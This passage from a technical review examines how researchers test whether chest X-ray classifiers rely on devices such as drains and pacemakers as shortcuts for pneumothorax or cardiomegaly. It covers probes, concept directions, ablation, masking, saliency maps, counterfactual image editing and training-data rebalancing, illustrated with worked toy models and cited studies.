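A drain neuron is more suggestive of shortcut learning in a model trained only on disease labels, because that training rewards detecting drains only when it helps predict disease. Even then, the neuron's label needs checking, and the neuron might have little influence on the pneumothorax score. Measuring that influence takes a separate test.

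## Whether a model that represents a device also relies on it

If a neuron responds to chest drains, the model encodes drains, meaning that its activations can be used to tell whether a film shows one. The model relies on drains only if changing the drain, and nothing else in the film, changes its pneumothorax score. The weakest test for reliance inside a model checks only whether the drain can be detected from the activations, while the strongest changes a neuron's value and recalculates the score.

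### Two models with the same drain neuron

Suppose that two models each contain a neuron $d$, which is 1 when a film shows a drain and 0 when it doesn't, and a neuron $p$, which is 1 when the edge of a collapsed lung is visible and 0 when it isn't. Naming software would probably label $d$ "chest tube" in both models. They differ only in how the last layer calculates the logit, the number that the function $\sigma$ turns into a score:

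$$\text{Model A: } 2p + 3d - 2 \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } 4p - 2$$

| Film | Score from Model A | Score from Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Re-expanded lung, drain still in place | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.6, Model A flags the patient whose lung has already re-expanded and misses the untreated one. Model B gets both right. Both models have the same drain neuron with the same label, but only Model A relies on the drain.

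Models can rely on a device to different degrees, and the measured amount depends on whether it is calculated from the logit or the score. A drain raises Model A's logit by 3 on every film, but it raises the score by 0.61 on a film without a pneumothorax and by 0.45 on a film with one, because the sigmoid $\sigma$ flattens as scores approach 1.

These are the results that four common tests would give for the two models:

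| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe that looks for the drain | 1 | 1 |
| Weight from the drain neuron to the logit | 3 | 0 |
| Change in the logit per step along a "drain" direction | 4 | 2 |
| Change in the score after setting $d$ to 0 (re-expanded lung with a drain) | −0.61 | 0 |

The third row wrongly suggests that Model B relies on drains. The error comes from the films used to find the direction.

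### Reading the device from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model. To test for drains, researchers would train it on films labelled for drains and measure how well it identifies drains on new films. The probe would identify them perfectly for both models, so its success is no evidence that a model relies on drains. The same limit applies to Pahde and colleagues' finding that cardiomegaly models encode pacemakers.

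A probe can also exaggerate how well a model encodes a device. In the training set from the earlier worked example, 75% of films with a pneumothorax and 25% of the others show a drain. If a model had the neuron $p$ but nothing that responded to drains, a probe could still use $p$ to separate films with and without a drain, with an AUROC of 0.75. The probe's AUROC would fall to 0.5 if it were tested only on films without a pneumothorax, which would reveal the problem. It is harder to rule out that a probe is detecting the ECG cables and other tubes that treated patients often have, instead of the drain.

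Another problem is that a layer can have far more activations than there are training images. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) report in *FastCAV* that the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations, and their experiments used 60 images that showed a concept and 60 random ones. With so few images, a linear classifier can separate almost any two training groups, even groups chosen at random. Only its accuracy on new images counts, and with radiographs those should come from other patients.

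A linear probe may also miss a device that the model encodes. For example, a drain might raise a neuron's activation on bedside films and lower it on standing films. The two effects could cancel out in a linear probe, but later layers could still recover the drain by combining the neuron's activation with the type of film.

### The weight from the neuron to the disease

In the last layer, a neuron's weight multiplied by the change in its activation gives its exact effect on the logit. The weight alone can mislead, because a weight of 3 on a neuron that varies only between 0 and 0.01 moves the logit by at most 0.03. Neurons in earlier layers have no such weight, because they affect the logit through many later neurons.

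Neurons other than the named one may also respond to the device. Suppose Model B has another neuron, $u$, which responds to drains but which the software has named "rib", and the model's logit is $4p + 3u - 2$. The weight on $d$ is still 0, yet the model relies on drains as heavily as Model A does. If the logit is $4p + 3d - 3u - 2$ instead, $d$ has a large weight but a drain doesn't change the logit, because the two effects cancel. The weight test is therefore reliable only if researchers have found every neuron in the layer that responds to the device.

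### Sensitivity along a concept direction

When information about a drain is spread across many neurons, researchers can test a direction in a layer's activations instead of a single neuron. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that represents a concept such as "drain". The standard way to find one is to train a linear classifier to separate images that show the concept from random images, then take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a faster method, which takes the direction from the average activation of all the images to the average activation of the concept images.

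TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) then measures how the disease logit responds to a small step in that direction:

$$S = \nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the film's activations, $h$ is the part of the network that turns them into the logit, and $v$ is the direction. If $S$ is positive, moving the film's activations slightly towards "drain" raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of films in a class, such as all films with a pneumothorax, for which $S$ is positive.

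The result depends heavily on which films are used to compute the direction. In the earlier training set, the average of $p$ is 0.75 on films with a drain and 0.25 on films without one. The averaging method therefore gives a "drain" direction that adds 0.5 to $p$ for every 1 it adds to $d$. One step in that direction raises Model A's logit by 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1, or 4. It raises Model B's by 4 × 0.5, or 2, even though drains have no effect on Model B. Both models would have a TCAV score of 100%. If pneumothorax were equally common in the two sets of films, the direction would change only $d$, and a step would raise Model A's logit by 3 and Model B's by 0. A linear classifier would avoid this error here because $d$ identifies drains perfectly, but with a noisier drain neuron it would usually give some weight to $p$.

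Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, calls such directions entangled. He showed this with artificial images of coloured shapes, gradually strengthening the association between red and triangles. He also found that a direction in one layer may have no counterpart with the same effect in another layer, and that a direction can depend on where the concept appears in the image. This dependence on position could matter for pacemakers, for example if nearly all the films used to find the direction showed one on the same side of the chest.

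Nicolson recommends finding directions in several layers, mapping which parts of the image they respond to, and checking how related concepts depend on each other. The last check would catch the mistake in the example. If the "drain" and "pneumothorax" directions both came from the earlier training set, the cosine between them would be 0.8, even though $p$ and $d$ are separate neurons. A value that high would be a reason to match the films and try again.

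Finding a direction normally requires labelled images, which are scarce for most devices. Nicolson's thesis also describes a version that uses words instead, published separately as *TextCAVs* (2024). It passes a phrase such as "chest tube" through a CLIP model, then uses a linear map to convert the output into the activations of the model under study. This gives a direction that can be used as in TCAV.

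To test this on radiographs, the researchers trained one classifier on a deliberately biased version of MIMIC-CXR and compared it with an unbiased one. In the biased model, 44 of the top 50 concepts for the affected class referred to the bias, compared with 13 in the unbiased model. The method can evidently detect a strong bias that researchers already know about. The 13 are harder to interpret because they could reflect a weaker correlation in the ordinary data or errors in matching words to activations. Some of the other high-ranking concepts seemed unrelated to the class. If the CLIP model had learned to associate the word "pneumothorax" with drains, its directions for the two could also be entangled.

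TCAV measures a model's response only to very small steps along a concept direction, and the model can respond differently to large ones. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) takes larger steps, moving a film's activations along concept directions until the classifier's prediction changes. Larger steps don't help if the direction is wrong. In the example, one full step along the unmatched "drain" direction raises Model B's score on a healthy film from 0.12 to 0.50.

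### Changing the neuron and recalculating the score

Ablation means setting a neuron to a fixed value, often zero, and running the rest of the network as usual. Researchers can also use the neuron's value from another film, so that the value is one the network produces. For the re-expanded lung with a drain, setting $d$ to zero lowers Model A's score from 0.73 to 0.12 and leaves Model B's unchanged. This is stronger evidence of reliance than a probe or a direction, because changing the neuron changed Model A's score.

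The test is valid only if the neuron carries information about the drain and nothing else. If it also responds to the edge of a collapsed lung, ablating it will lower the scores of pneumothorax films partly by removing real evidence of pneumothorax. The mislabelled neurons in the previous section could also mislead, because if software had labelled a pneumothorax neuron "chest tube", ablating it would make a sound model appear to rely on drains.

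Backup pathways cause the opposite error by hiding reliance. If an earlier layer of Model A has two drain neurons and the last layer's $d$ takes the larger of their values, ablating either neuron leaves the score at 0.73, and only ablating both reduces it to 0.12. Reliance can also be spread across many neurons. If ten neurons respond to drains and each has a weight of 0.3, ablating one lowers the score only from 0.73 to 0.67. A large drop after ablation is therefore more informative than no change. Ablating a group of neurons reduces the risk of missing reliance, but a larger group is more likely to include neurons with other functions.

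Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, tested groups of neurons in a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR. They began with radiographic signs mentioned in the reports, such as the outline of the heart or a blunted angle between the diaphragm and the chest wall. For each sign, they trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and kept the neurons whose weights were not zero. Some neurons proved relevant to several signs. They warned that the network might not use the signs that these probes had found, so they added a second stage:

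1. Use an image generator to edit a film until the classifier's decision flips.
2. Run both versions of the film through the network and record the activations.
3. Put the sign's neurons at their values from the edited film, and keep all the others at their original values.
4. Calculate how much the disease score changes.

They call this change the indirect effect, because it is the part of the edit's effect that passes through the chosen neurons:

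$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{\text{score with only those neurons swapped}}{\text{original score}} - 1$$

They average this over many films. To measure the direct effect, they instead hold the chosen neurons at their original values and swap all the others.

Suppose the generator turns a film showing a pneumothorax and a drain into one with neither. Model A's score falls from 0.95 to 0.12, a drop of about 87%. Swapping only $d$ gives a score of 0.50, so the indirect effect through the drain neuron is −48%. Holding $d$ fixed and swapping $p$ gives 0.73, a direct effect of −23%. The two effects don't add up to the total because $\sigma$ is nonlinear. For Model B, the indirect effect through $d$ is 0.

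In Singla and colleagues' study, the edits reliably flipped the classifier's decisions for cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and edema (fluid in the lungs). The largest indirect effects came from the third of the network's four blocks of layers, which also gave the best probes. Groups of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Ranking the signs by TCAV gave the same top ten for each disease, in a slightly different order. TCAV and swapping can therefore give similar rankings for signs of disease in a real model, but they may differ for a device that only accompanies the disease.

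They did not report results for drains or other devices. Applying the method to a drain would require some care, because the chosen neurons contribute to the indirect effect only if the edit changes their activations. If the generator removed the pneumothorax and left the drain in place, the indirect effect through $d$ would be zero even in Model A. The probe that selects the "drain" neurons could also pick some that respond to pneumothorax, for the same reason that concept directions become entangled.

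*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) builds this kind of analysis into training, so that the concepts active in the network are the ones that cause its output. This could make explanations of a new model more trustworthy but would not help with a model already in use.

All these methods test whether the model relies on an internal feature, which may correspond only loosely to the device. Editing the drain out of the radiograph avoids having to find the right neurons, but it has its own problems.

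### Planted shortcuts and the layers where they appear

Researchers can be surer of what a shortcut does when they add it themselves. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added artificial shortcuts to 2,914 CheXpert training films, half with a pneumothorax and half with no findings. One shortcut was faint random noise across the whole image, meant to resemble the effects of different X-ray machines. Another was a small square, in a fixed or random position, meant to resemble hospital tags and devices.

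They trained one network on the original films and others on films where the shortcut matched the diagnosis perfectly. They then attached a probe to each of many layers. These probes predicted pneumothorax, unlike the device probes described above. For each layer, the researchers measured the probe's confidence, which is the distance of its scores $f(x)$ from 0.5:

$$C = \sum_x |f(x) - 0.5|$$

A film that scores 0.9 adds 0.4 to the total, and so does a film that scores 0.1.

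The networks trained with shortcuts were more confident than the network trained on the original films. The extra confidence appeared in the earliest layers when the shortcut was noise, but mainly in the later layers when it was a square. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise consists of very simple features that a network can detect almost at once, whereas a square takes more processing. They saw similar patterns in other networks and datasets.

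This does not necessarily conflict with Murali and colleagues, who found that predictions settled earlier in the network when the pneumothorax films had drains. They were comparing drains with the pneumothorax itself, and a drain could well emerge later than noise but earlier than the edge of a collapsed lung.

Boland and colleagues also measured reliance directly by testing the networks on films where the shortcut was equally common with and without a pneumothorax, and on films with no shortcut at all:

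| Shortcut in training | AUROC, shortcut balanced | AUROC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.489 | 0.491 |
| Square, fixed position | 0.533 | 0.599 |
| Square, random position | 0.554 | 0.704 |

The network trained on the original films had an AUROC of 0.754 on films with no shortcut. The network trained with randomly placed squares came fairly close to this when no squares were present, so it had learned to recognise pneumothorax. When squares were present, its performance dropped almost to chance. A probe for real signs of pneumothorax would probably have succeeded on this network, but this would have been falsely reassuring, because the squares overrode those signs. The network trained with noise was no better than guessing in either test, so there is no evidence that it had learned to recognise the disease.

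Reliance also rose steadily with the strength of the correlation. The researchers compared how many pneumothoraces each network detected with the shortcut present and with it absent. For randomly placed squares, the gap in sensitivity was 20 percentage points when the shortcut matched the diagnosis in 75% of training films, 42 points at 85%, 79 points at 95% and 99 points at 100%. The network trained on the original films had a gap of less than 2 points. Drains in hospital films never match the diagnosis perfectly, so the 75% and 85% results are probably the closest to real conditions. (Boland and colleagues designed the experiments to test a training method that reduces reliance.)

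### Probing MedCLIP for real drains

Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same layer patterns with real shortcuts. They studied MedCLIP's image network, a ResNet-50 trained on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and two other datasets. In an earlier test, many of MedCLIP's pneumothorax scores clustered around 0.5 when it matched radiographs with phrases. This was puzzling, because Boland and colleagues' results suggest that a model using shortcuts should be overconfident.

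They froze the network and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax on NIH films, then repeated this on PadChest films for pneumothorax and cardiomegaly.

On the NIH films, the final probe had an AUROC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Confidence stayed low in all groups until block 13. From there, it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 on films with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 on films without one, though within that second group it was higher when a drain was present. The researchers concluded that drains behave like Boland and colleagues' squares, which also had their effect in later layers.

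The evidence for this is weak. The researchers trained the probes only to detect pneumothorax, so the rise after block 13 could just reflect the lung's edge becoming readable there. A ResNet-50 also doubles its number of channels after its thirteenth block, which gives the later probes more features to use. The difference among films without a pneumothorax is more interesting, because the disease can't explain it. But higher confidence could mean either that drains pushed the scores towards 1, as a shortcut would, or that the scores were closer to 0, which is correct for these patients. Plotting the scores would show which.

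The probes were also poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the films that score 0.8 have the disease. On NIH films the final probe was overconfident, though slightly less so when drains were present. Overconfidence would fit a shortcut, but it could also have other causes. Only 3.1% of the training films showed a pneumothorax, so a well-calibrated probe would give most healthy films a score near 0, which is a confidence of almost 0.5. The probe's confidence on these films was less than half that, so many healthy films must have scored much too high. The way the researchers trained the probes could explain this.

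The small gap of 0.028 between the drain groups doesn't show that drains had little effect. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same negatives, the overall AUROC would have been about 0.830, the average of the two groups' AUROCs weighted by group size. It was 0.839, which suggests that they compared films with the same drain status. As the earlier worked example showed, that comparison can't reveal a constant boost to the model's score from a drain. The published figures are consistent with an AUROC of about 0.85 for pairs with opposite drain status, whichever film had the drain. They are equally consistent with an AUROC of 0.90 when only the pneumothorax film had a drain and 0.74 when only the other film had one.

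Even that calculation relies on automatic drain labels for the negatives, and these labels probably mark far too many films as having a drain. If so, the two groups of negatives were more alike than their labels suggest, which would make a real effect of drains on the scores look smaller.

The same arithmetic is more revealing for pneumothorax in PadChest, where the films came from two makes of X-ray machine. The AUROC was 0.801 for Philips films and 0.852 for Imaging Dynamics films, but 0.875 for all the films together. The test set had 78 pneumothoraces from Philips machines and only four from Imaging Dynamics machines. For the overall AUROC to be so high, the probe must have ranked the Philips pneumothoraces above healthy Imaging Dynamics films at least 94% of the time, but it ranked them above healthy Philips films only 80% of the time. The probe therefore seems to have used the make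 of machine, or something about the patients X-rayed on it.

In this test, confidence jumped as early as block 3, which would be consistent with noise from the machine. However, the Imaging Dynamics films also have a letter "R" on them, which is more like a planted square, and Pedersen and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their plots whether the noise or the letter was responsible.

The biggest limitation is that the probes are new classifiers. If researchers froze Models A and B and trained a pneumothorax probe on $p$ and $d$, they would get the same probe for both, because the models' neurons are identical. The probe would give some weight to $d$ if drains helped to predict the training labels, whether or not the original model did. Similarly, the MedCLIP probes show what a new classifier can learn from MedCLIP's activations and NIH labels, but not how MedCLIP uses drains when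 it matches a film with a phrase. To find that out, researchers would need to keep MedCLIP's own scoring, change the part of its activations that encodes the drain, and measure how closely the film still matches the word "pneumothorax".

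## Testing by masking or editing the image

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a device is to change only the device in the image and see whether the disease score changes. This compares each film with an altered copy of itself, so differences between patients can't explain the result, as they could in a subgroup test. It is hard to edit the device without changing anything else. Some researchers have covered parts of the film with black masks, and others have used image generators to add or remove a device or a disease.

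### What a paired test measures

Let $f(x_i)$ be the disease score for film $i$, and $f(x_i')$ the score for its edited copy. The basic measure is the average difference over $N$ pairs:

$$\text{mean change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x_i') - f(x_i)\right]$$

Weng and colleagues, who edited pacemakers and drains, calculate the average change in score separately for films that lose a device and films that gain one, because the two effects would otherwise cancel. They also average the absolute differences, which shows whether individual scores moved in opposite directions. Another useful measure is the share of decisions that flip because the score crosses the alarm threshold.

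Models A and B from the earlier example show how the measures differ on two films with a drain, one showing a pneumothorax and the other a re-expanded lung. Erasing the drain lowers Model A's scores from 0.95 to 0.50 on the first film and from 0.73 to 0.12 on the second, a mean change of −0.53. Both decisions flip at a threshold of 0.6, but only the second flips at 0.4, although the model relies on the drain just as much. Erasing the drain doesn't change Model B's scores.

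An edit that changes only the drain must remove the whole tube but keep the edge of the lung, the size of the air pocket, the other tubes, and any letters printed on the film. The result also has to look like a real radiograph, because a model may respond unpredictably to an image unlike any in its training data. Two real films of one patient, taken before and after a doctor inserts a drain, differ in more than the drain, because the drain also removes the air.

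A paired test that edits the suspected cue can reveal a shortcut that accuracy misses when the test set has the same bias as the training set. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) demonstrates this with the radiograph's view instead of a device. Under the strongest bias, switching the view produced a change rate of 0.593 in a model for pleural effusion.

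### Hiding the lungs

Masking is the simplest kind of edit. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used it to find out how well a model could do without seeing the lungs. They took 93,203 frontal films from PadChest, with lung outlines drawn by software, and made five versions of the dataset:

- the full films
- films with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- films with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
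- films showing only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- films showing only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained a DenseNet-121 on each version and tested every model on all five. The model trained on full films had an AUROC of 0.86 for pleural effusion when the lungs were blacked out, but only 0.47 when everything except the lungs was hidden. With the whole rectangle visible, its AUROC was 0.91.

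The 0.86 is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because masking the lungs may not hide all signs of an effusion. Pleural fluid lies outside the air-filled lung, so a mask that follows the lung's outline may leave some of it visible. An effusion also changes the shape of the lungs, and the shape of the blacked-out area could reveal this. The 0.47 could partly reflect that the model had not been trained on images of lungs against a black background. Its activations for these lung-only films had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with those for the full films, compared with 0.90 for films without lungs.

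Blacking out the rectangle removes the shape and most of the chest, including the heart. A model trained and tested on these masked films still had an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia, so cues outside the rectangle must predict the label. But this result doesn't show whether a model trained on full films uses those cues.

Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 films, three for each combination of disease and masking. The films with the lungs masked out contained 35 cases of the five diseases, and the resident found two. In both cases, the mask had followed the lung outline, and one was an enlarged heart that was still visible. This suggests the models were using cues that a radiologist wouldn't recognise as signs of disease. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models had trained on thousands of masked films and the resident had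 practised on ten films. The resident also didn't know whether each film was a PA or an AP view.

None of this shows that the cues were devices. Blacking out the rectangle can leave the neck, shoulders, arms and upper abdomen visible. Those areas might contain a breathing tube, ECG cables or the end of a feeding tube, but they might also contain printed letters and signs of the patient's posture or build.

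Testing at another hospital could have helped distinguish device cues from local markers, since device cues should carry over better. On NIH films, the models trained on images with the lungs removed had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63. However, these were full films, which the models had not been trained on. Models trained on the lungs alone did about as badly, so it is unclear from the low scores which cues failed to carry over.

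Masking only the device would be a closer test, but a black strip over a drain still has the drain's shape. A wider rectangle hides the shape, but also covers part of the lung and perhaps the edge of the pneumothorax. Covering an equal area elsewhere on the film would show how much the mask itself changes the model's score, but wouldn't correct for the loss of the pneumothorax edge.

### What a saliency map can suggest

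A saliency map, or heat map, colours each part of a film by its estimated influence on the disease score. Grad-CAM, a common method, combines the activations from a late layer of the network, giving more weight to those that would raise the score most. SHAP hides patches of the film in many combinations and divides the resulting changes in the score among the patches.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues, in *Automated Identification of Challenging Samples in Medical Imaging*, used a version of Grad-CAM on a pneumothorax model trained on SIIM-ACR. They concluded from the maps and a review by two radiologists that the model focused more on support devices. Films that the model scored high had more devices, whether or not they showed a pneumothorax. This gives good reason to suspect a shortcut, but the study doesn't measure how much any score would change without the device. They had trained the model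 with bias amplification, so it may have relied on devices more than an ordinary model would.

A saliency map may be bright over a drain because of the lung edge beside it, especially if the map is too coarse to separate the two. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) also note in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* that earlier research found some saliency methods do little more than detect edges. A drain has some of the sharpest edges on a chest film, so such a method could highlight it regardless of which features the model used.

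SHAP comes closer to an experiment because it recalculates the score after hiding each combination of patches. In one example from Sourget and colleagues, it highlighted both the pacemaker and the heart as raising the cardiomegaly score. But a patch over the pacemaker also hides the tissue behind it, and one film can't show how common the effect is. SHAP could also miss a cue spread across the whole film, such as noise from a particular X-ray machine. Still, the map suggests the hypothesis that removing the pacemaker would lower the score.

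### Adding and removing devices

Weng and colleagues tested that hypothesis with the pacemaker edits described earlier. Their editor is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. It works like this:

1. Add noise to the film until some of its detail is lost.
2. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, use a separate classifier to steer the image towards one without the device (or with it), and penalise differences from the original.
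3. From halfway through, compare the emerging image with the original and restore the areas that have barely changed, so that the edit stays local.
4. Give the original and the edited film to the disease model and compare its scores.

To reduce the risk that the editor would also shrink the heart, the researchers trained the classifier in the second step only on films with the disease, so that it couldn't use an enlarged heart to detect a pacemaker.

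They ran the same test with drains on NIH films:

| Pneumothorax films with a drain in training | Average change after removing the drain | Average change after adding one | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |

Adding a drain raised the score more in models trained on more skewed data, as expected from a shortcut. Removing a drain hardly changed the score, even for the 100% model, even though that model had done far worse when drains no longer matched the disease. Anyone who tested only removal would have concluded that this model barely used drains.

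The most likely reason is that the editor often failed to remove the drains. In a separate check on films with a device, the edit changed the device classifier's score by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. Either much of the drain was still visible, or the classifier's score for it was not high before the edit. The steering also fades once the classifier's prediction flips, which can happen before the device is gone. A paired test should therefore report how completely the edit removed the device, preferably judged by a person or a different detector.

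The 50% models also provide some evidence that the edits did not alter the disease. After the editor swapped the device status of the balanced test films, the AUROC went from 0.73 to 0.74 for the cardiomegaly model and from 0.71 to 0.70 for the pneumothorax model. If the edits had often erased or created the disease, both AUROCs should have fallen. Changing every film's score by the same amount would not have affected the AUROC, but these models' average scores also barely changed.

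### Removing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead erased the pneumothorax and kept the drain, so the image resembles that of a patient whose lung has re-expanded. A good model's decision should flip after this edit, but not when only the drain changes.

Their films came from CANDID-PTX, a collection with hand-drawn outlines of both pneumothoraces and drains. Only 1% of its films show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the real test set had just 16 of them. The editor was a diffusion model trained on 487,680 films from MIMIC-CXR, NIH and CheXpert, which takes instructions as text. The researchers gave it the phrase "No acute cardiopulmonary process" and two masks:

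- The edit mask covers the pneumothorax. The text steers the generator only inside this area.
- The keep mask covers the drain. After each step, the program restores the original image there.

The generator can also adjust the rest of the film, but without following the text. This avoids a visible seam around the edited area.

The method produced 628 usable films. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX correctly classified 93.3% of the real test films but only 17.9% of the edited ones, so it still reported a pneumothorax on about 82% of the edited films. The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because the real test set included films with and without a pneumothorax, while every edited film should count as negative. Even so, a model that relied on the lung edge should have classified most of the edited films as negative.

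Smudges left by the editing could also have caused false alarms. To check this, Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second model, trained on SIIM-ACR to both detect and outline pneumothorax. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the real films and 81.7% on the edited ones. If the edited films had been full of obvious artefacts or leftover air, this model should have failed on many more. The researchers think the drop reflects a mild reliance on drains, although imperfect edits could explain some of it.

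The same kind of check worked better in their COVID-19 experiment, where the positive and negative films came from different hospitals. The accuracy of a model trained on this biased mixture fell from 99.1% to 5.5% after the editor removed the signs of disease. A model trained on positives and negatives from the same source scored 74.4% on the real films and 76.0% on the edited ones.

The drain experiment shows that something left on the film kept the first model's score high. The drain is the obvious candidate, but other tubes and air under the skin also remained. Some of the pneumothorax may have remained too, because a drain often runs through the air it is removing, and the program restores the original image wherever the keep mask overlaps the erase mask. Rescoring the edited films with the drain also erased would show how many of the false alarms it caused. To measure how many came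 from the editing itself, the pneumothorax could be erased from films that never had a drain.

Pérez-García and colleagues also used the editor to add pacemakers to healthy films, to test models that outline the lungs. The overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 97.4 to 85.0 for a model trained mostly on healthy patients, which tended to trace around the pacemaker. It fell from 95.5 to 87.3 for a model trained on more varied films. A device can therefore cause errors in a model's outline just by covering part of the lung. These errors could also affect a disease model that first crops each film to the lungs.

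### Editing by text prompt alone

Outlining every drain and pneumothorax by hand is slow. *PRISM* avoids this by adapting Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, to CheXpert films. The user describes the existing film ("lots of medical devices") and the version they want ("without medical devices"), and the program edits the film without masks.

The editor's device edits changed each film by an average of 0.031 per pixel, compared with 0.091 for an older editor steered by a classifier. They changed the device score by an average of 0.845, compared with 0.781, but this second comparison is weak because the researchers used a different classifier for each editor. Neither comparison measures reliance on devices, and the study doesn't report how much a disease score changed on average when the editor removed them. The training captions used CheXpert's single label for all devices,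 so it would be hard to use this editor to test drains separately from pacemakers.

In one check of the edits, the researchers had the program reproduce films without changing anything, and the classifier's outputs barely changed. This is a useful control because any change in score must come from the editing process. But the program did garble small letters in the corners. If those letters include "PORTABLE", an edit meant to remove a tube also removes a cue to how sick the patient was.

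Second, they ran a classifier on the edited films to confirm that the other findings were still there. This check is circular if the classifier relies on devices. In an example from *PRISM*, the older editor left an effusion almost untouched, but the classifier judged the patient healthy. The researchers attribute this to the classifier associating effusions with devices. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a tool for adding diseases to real films, notes that radiologists had not reviewed the output of some earlier editors.

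Some edits failed because they changed more than the devices. On one film with several tubes, the program redrew the anatomy behind them incorrectly. On another, removing the devices also made the patient look more female. The program may have learned that films without devices more often show women, which would fit the labelled CheXpert films, where women without a pneumothorax had drains less often. If a model's pneumothorax score changed after this edit, the cause could be the patient's apparent sex rather than the missing devices.

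### Editors that learn the same correlation

An editor learns from chest films from the same hospitals as the disease model, so it can learn that drains and pneumothoraces go together. Pérez-García and colleagues found this when they used an older method without masks to remove the pneumothorax. In one example, the drain vanished too. They also tried a method that draws its own edit mask. Its masks often included the drain and missed parts of the pneumothorax, and their overlap with the hand-drawn outlines was only 18 on the same scale from 0 to 100.

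Models A and B show how such mistakes affect a test. The film has both a pneumothorax and a drain:

| Intended edit | What actually disappears | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the drain | Drain only | 0.95 → 0.50 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Remove the drain | Drain and pneumothorax | 0.95 → 0.12 | 0.88 → 0.12 |
| Remove the pneumothorax | Pneumothorax only | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.12 |
| Remove the pneumothorax | Pneumothorax and drain | 0.95 → 0.12 | 0.88 → 0.12 |

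If the editor removes both the drain and the pneumothorax when asked to remove only the drain, Model B wrongly appears to rely on drains. If it removes both when asked to remove only the pneumothorax, Model A wrongly appears sound. The second mistake is more dangerous because it could lead a hospital to trust a model that flags every patient with a drain.

Automatic filters offer only partial protection. Pérez-García and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether each image had changed in the way the text described. Their score is the cosine between the change in the model's output for the image, $\Delta I$, and the change in its output for the text, $\Delta T$:

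$$S = \frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

The researchers discarded edits that scored below 0.2. This filter can catch an edit that left the pneumothorax in place, but they acknowledge that its underlying model may be biased and that it doesn't detect the artefacts of the older methods. If the model had learned to associate the word "pneumothorax" with drains, it might give higher scores to edits that removed both the pneumothorax and the drain.

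Masks give better protection if their outlines are accurate. The outlines in CANDID-PTX often missed the borders of the drain or the pneumothorax, so the researchers widened them by five pixels. Thin devices are harder still. Maksudov and colleagues edited films with a simple autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They often saw no meaningful change for small findings, which they attribute partly to the coarse rebuilt images. A network with this weakness could blur a central line out of every film, including those it should leave unchanged.

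## Training models to rely less on devices

Developers who find that a model relies on a device can change the training films and labels, the training procedure, or the way the model uses its internal features. In experiments, several of these remedies improved pneumothorax detection in patients without a drain, but some also lowered accuracy on films where the drain and the disease appear together. Almost all the remedies require someone to know about the device at some stage. The main exception is outlining the disease on the training films, which takes a lot of expert time.

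### How to judge a remedy

Overall accuracy can hide both the problem and the improvement, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy. They split the test films into four groups by whether disease and a device are present, calculate the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest. The table applies this to the earlier example, with an alarm threshold of 0.6 and the same mix of films as the training set. One model uses both the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung, and the other uses only the edge.

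| | Drain and edge | Edge only |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 75% | 75% |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 0% | 75% |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 75% | 75% |
| Neither | 100% | 75% |
| All films | 75% | 75% |
| Worst group | 0% | 75% |

The two models have the same overall accuracy, but the edge-only model has a lower AUROC on these films (0.75 versus 0.84). It reads the lungs just as well as the other model, whose higher AUROC comes from using the drain. A successful remedy should therefore lower the overall AUROC wherever drains and pneumothorax are correlated, unless it also improves the model's reading of the lungs.

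Worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure because it changes with the alarm threshold and often depends on a small number of films. It also requires a device label for every test film, so developers whose method needs no drain labels still need them to check that it worked.

### Changing the films and labels

The simplest remedy is to balance the training films so that drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax. In the worked example, two of the four groups have 250 films and the other two have 750. A developer could discard films until every group has 250, which loses half the data, or keep them all and give each film in the small groups three times the weight. Either way, the drain no longer helps to predict the label. Consistent with this, adding or removing a device barely changed the average scores of Weng and colleagues' models trained on balanced films.

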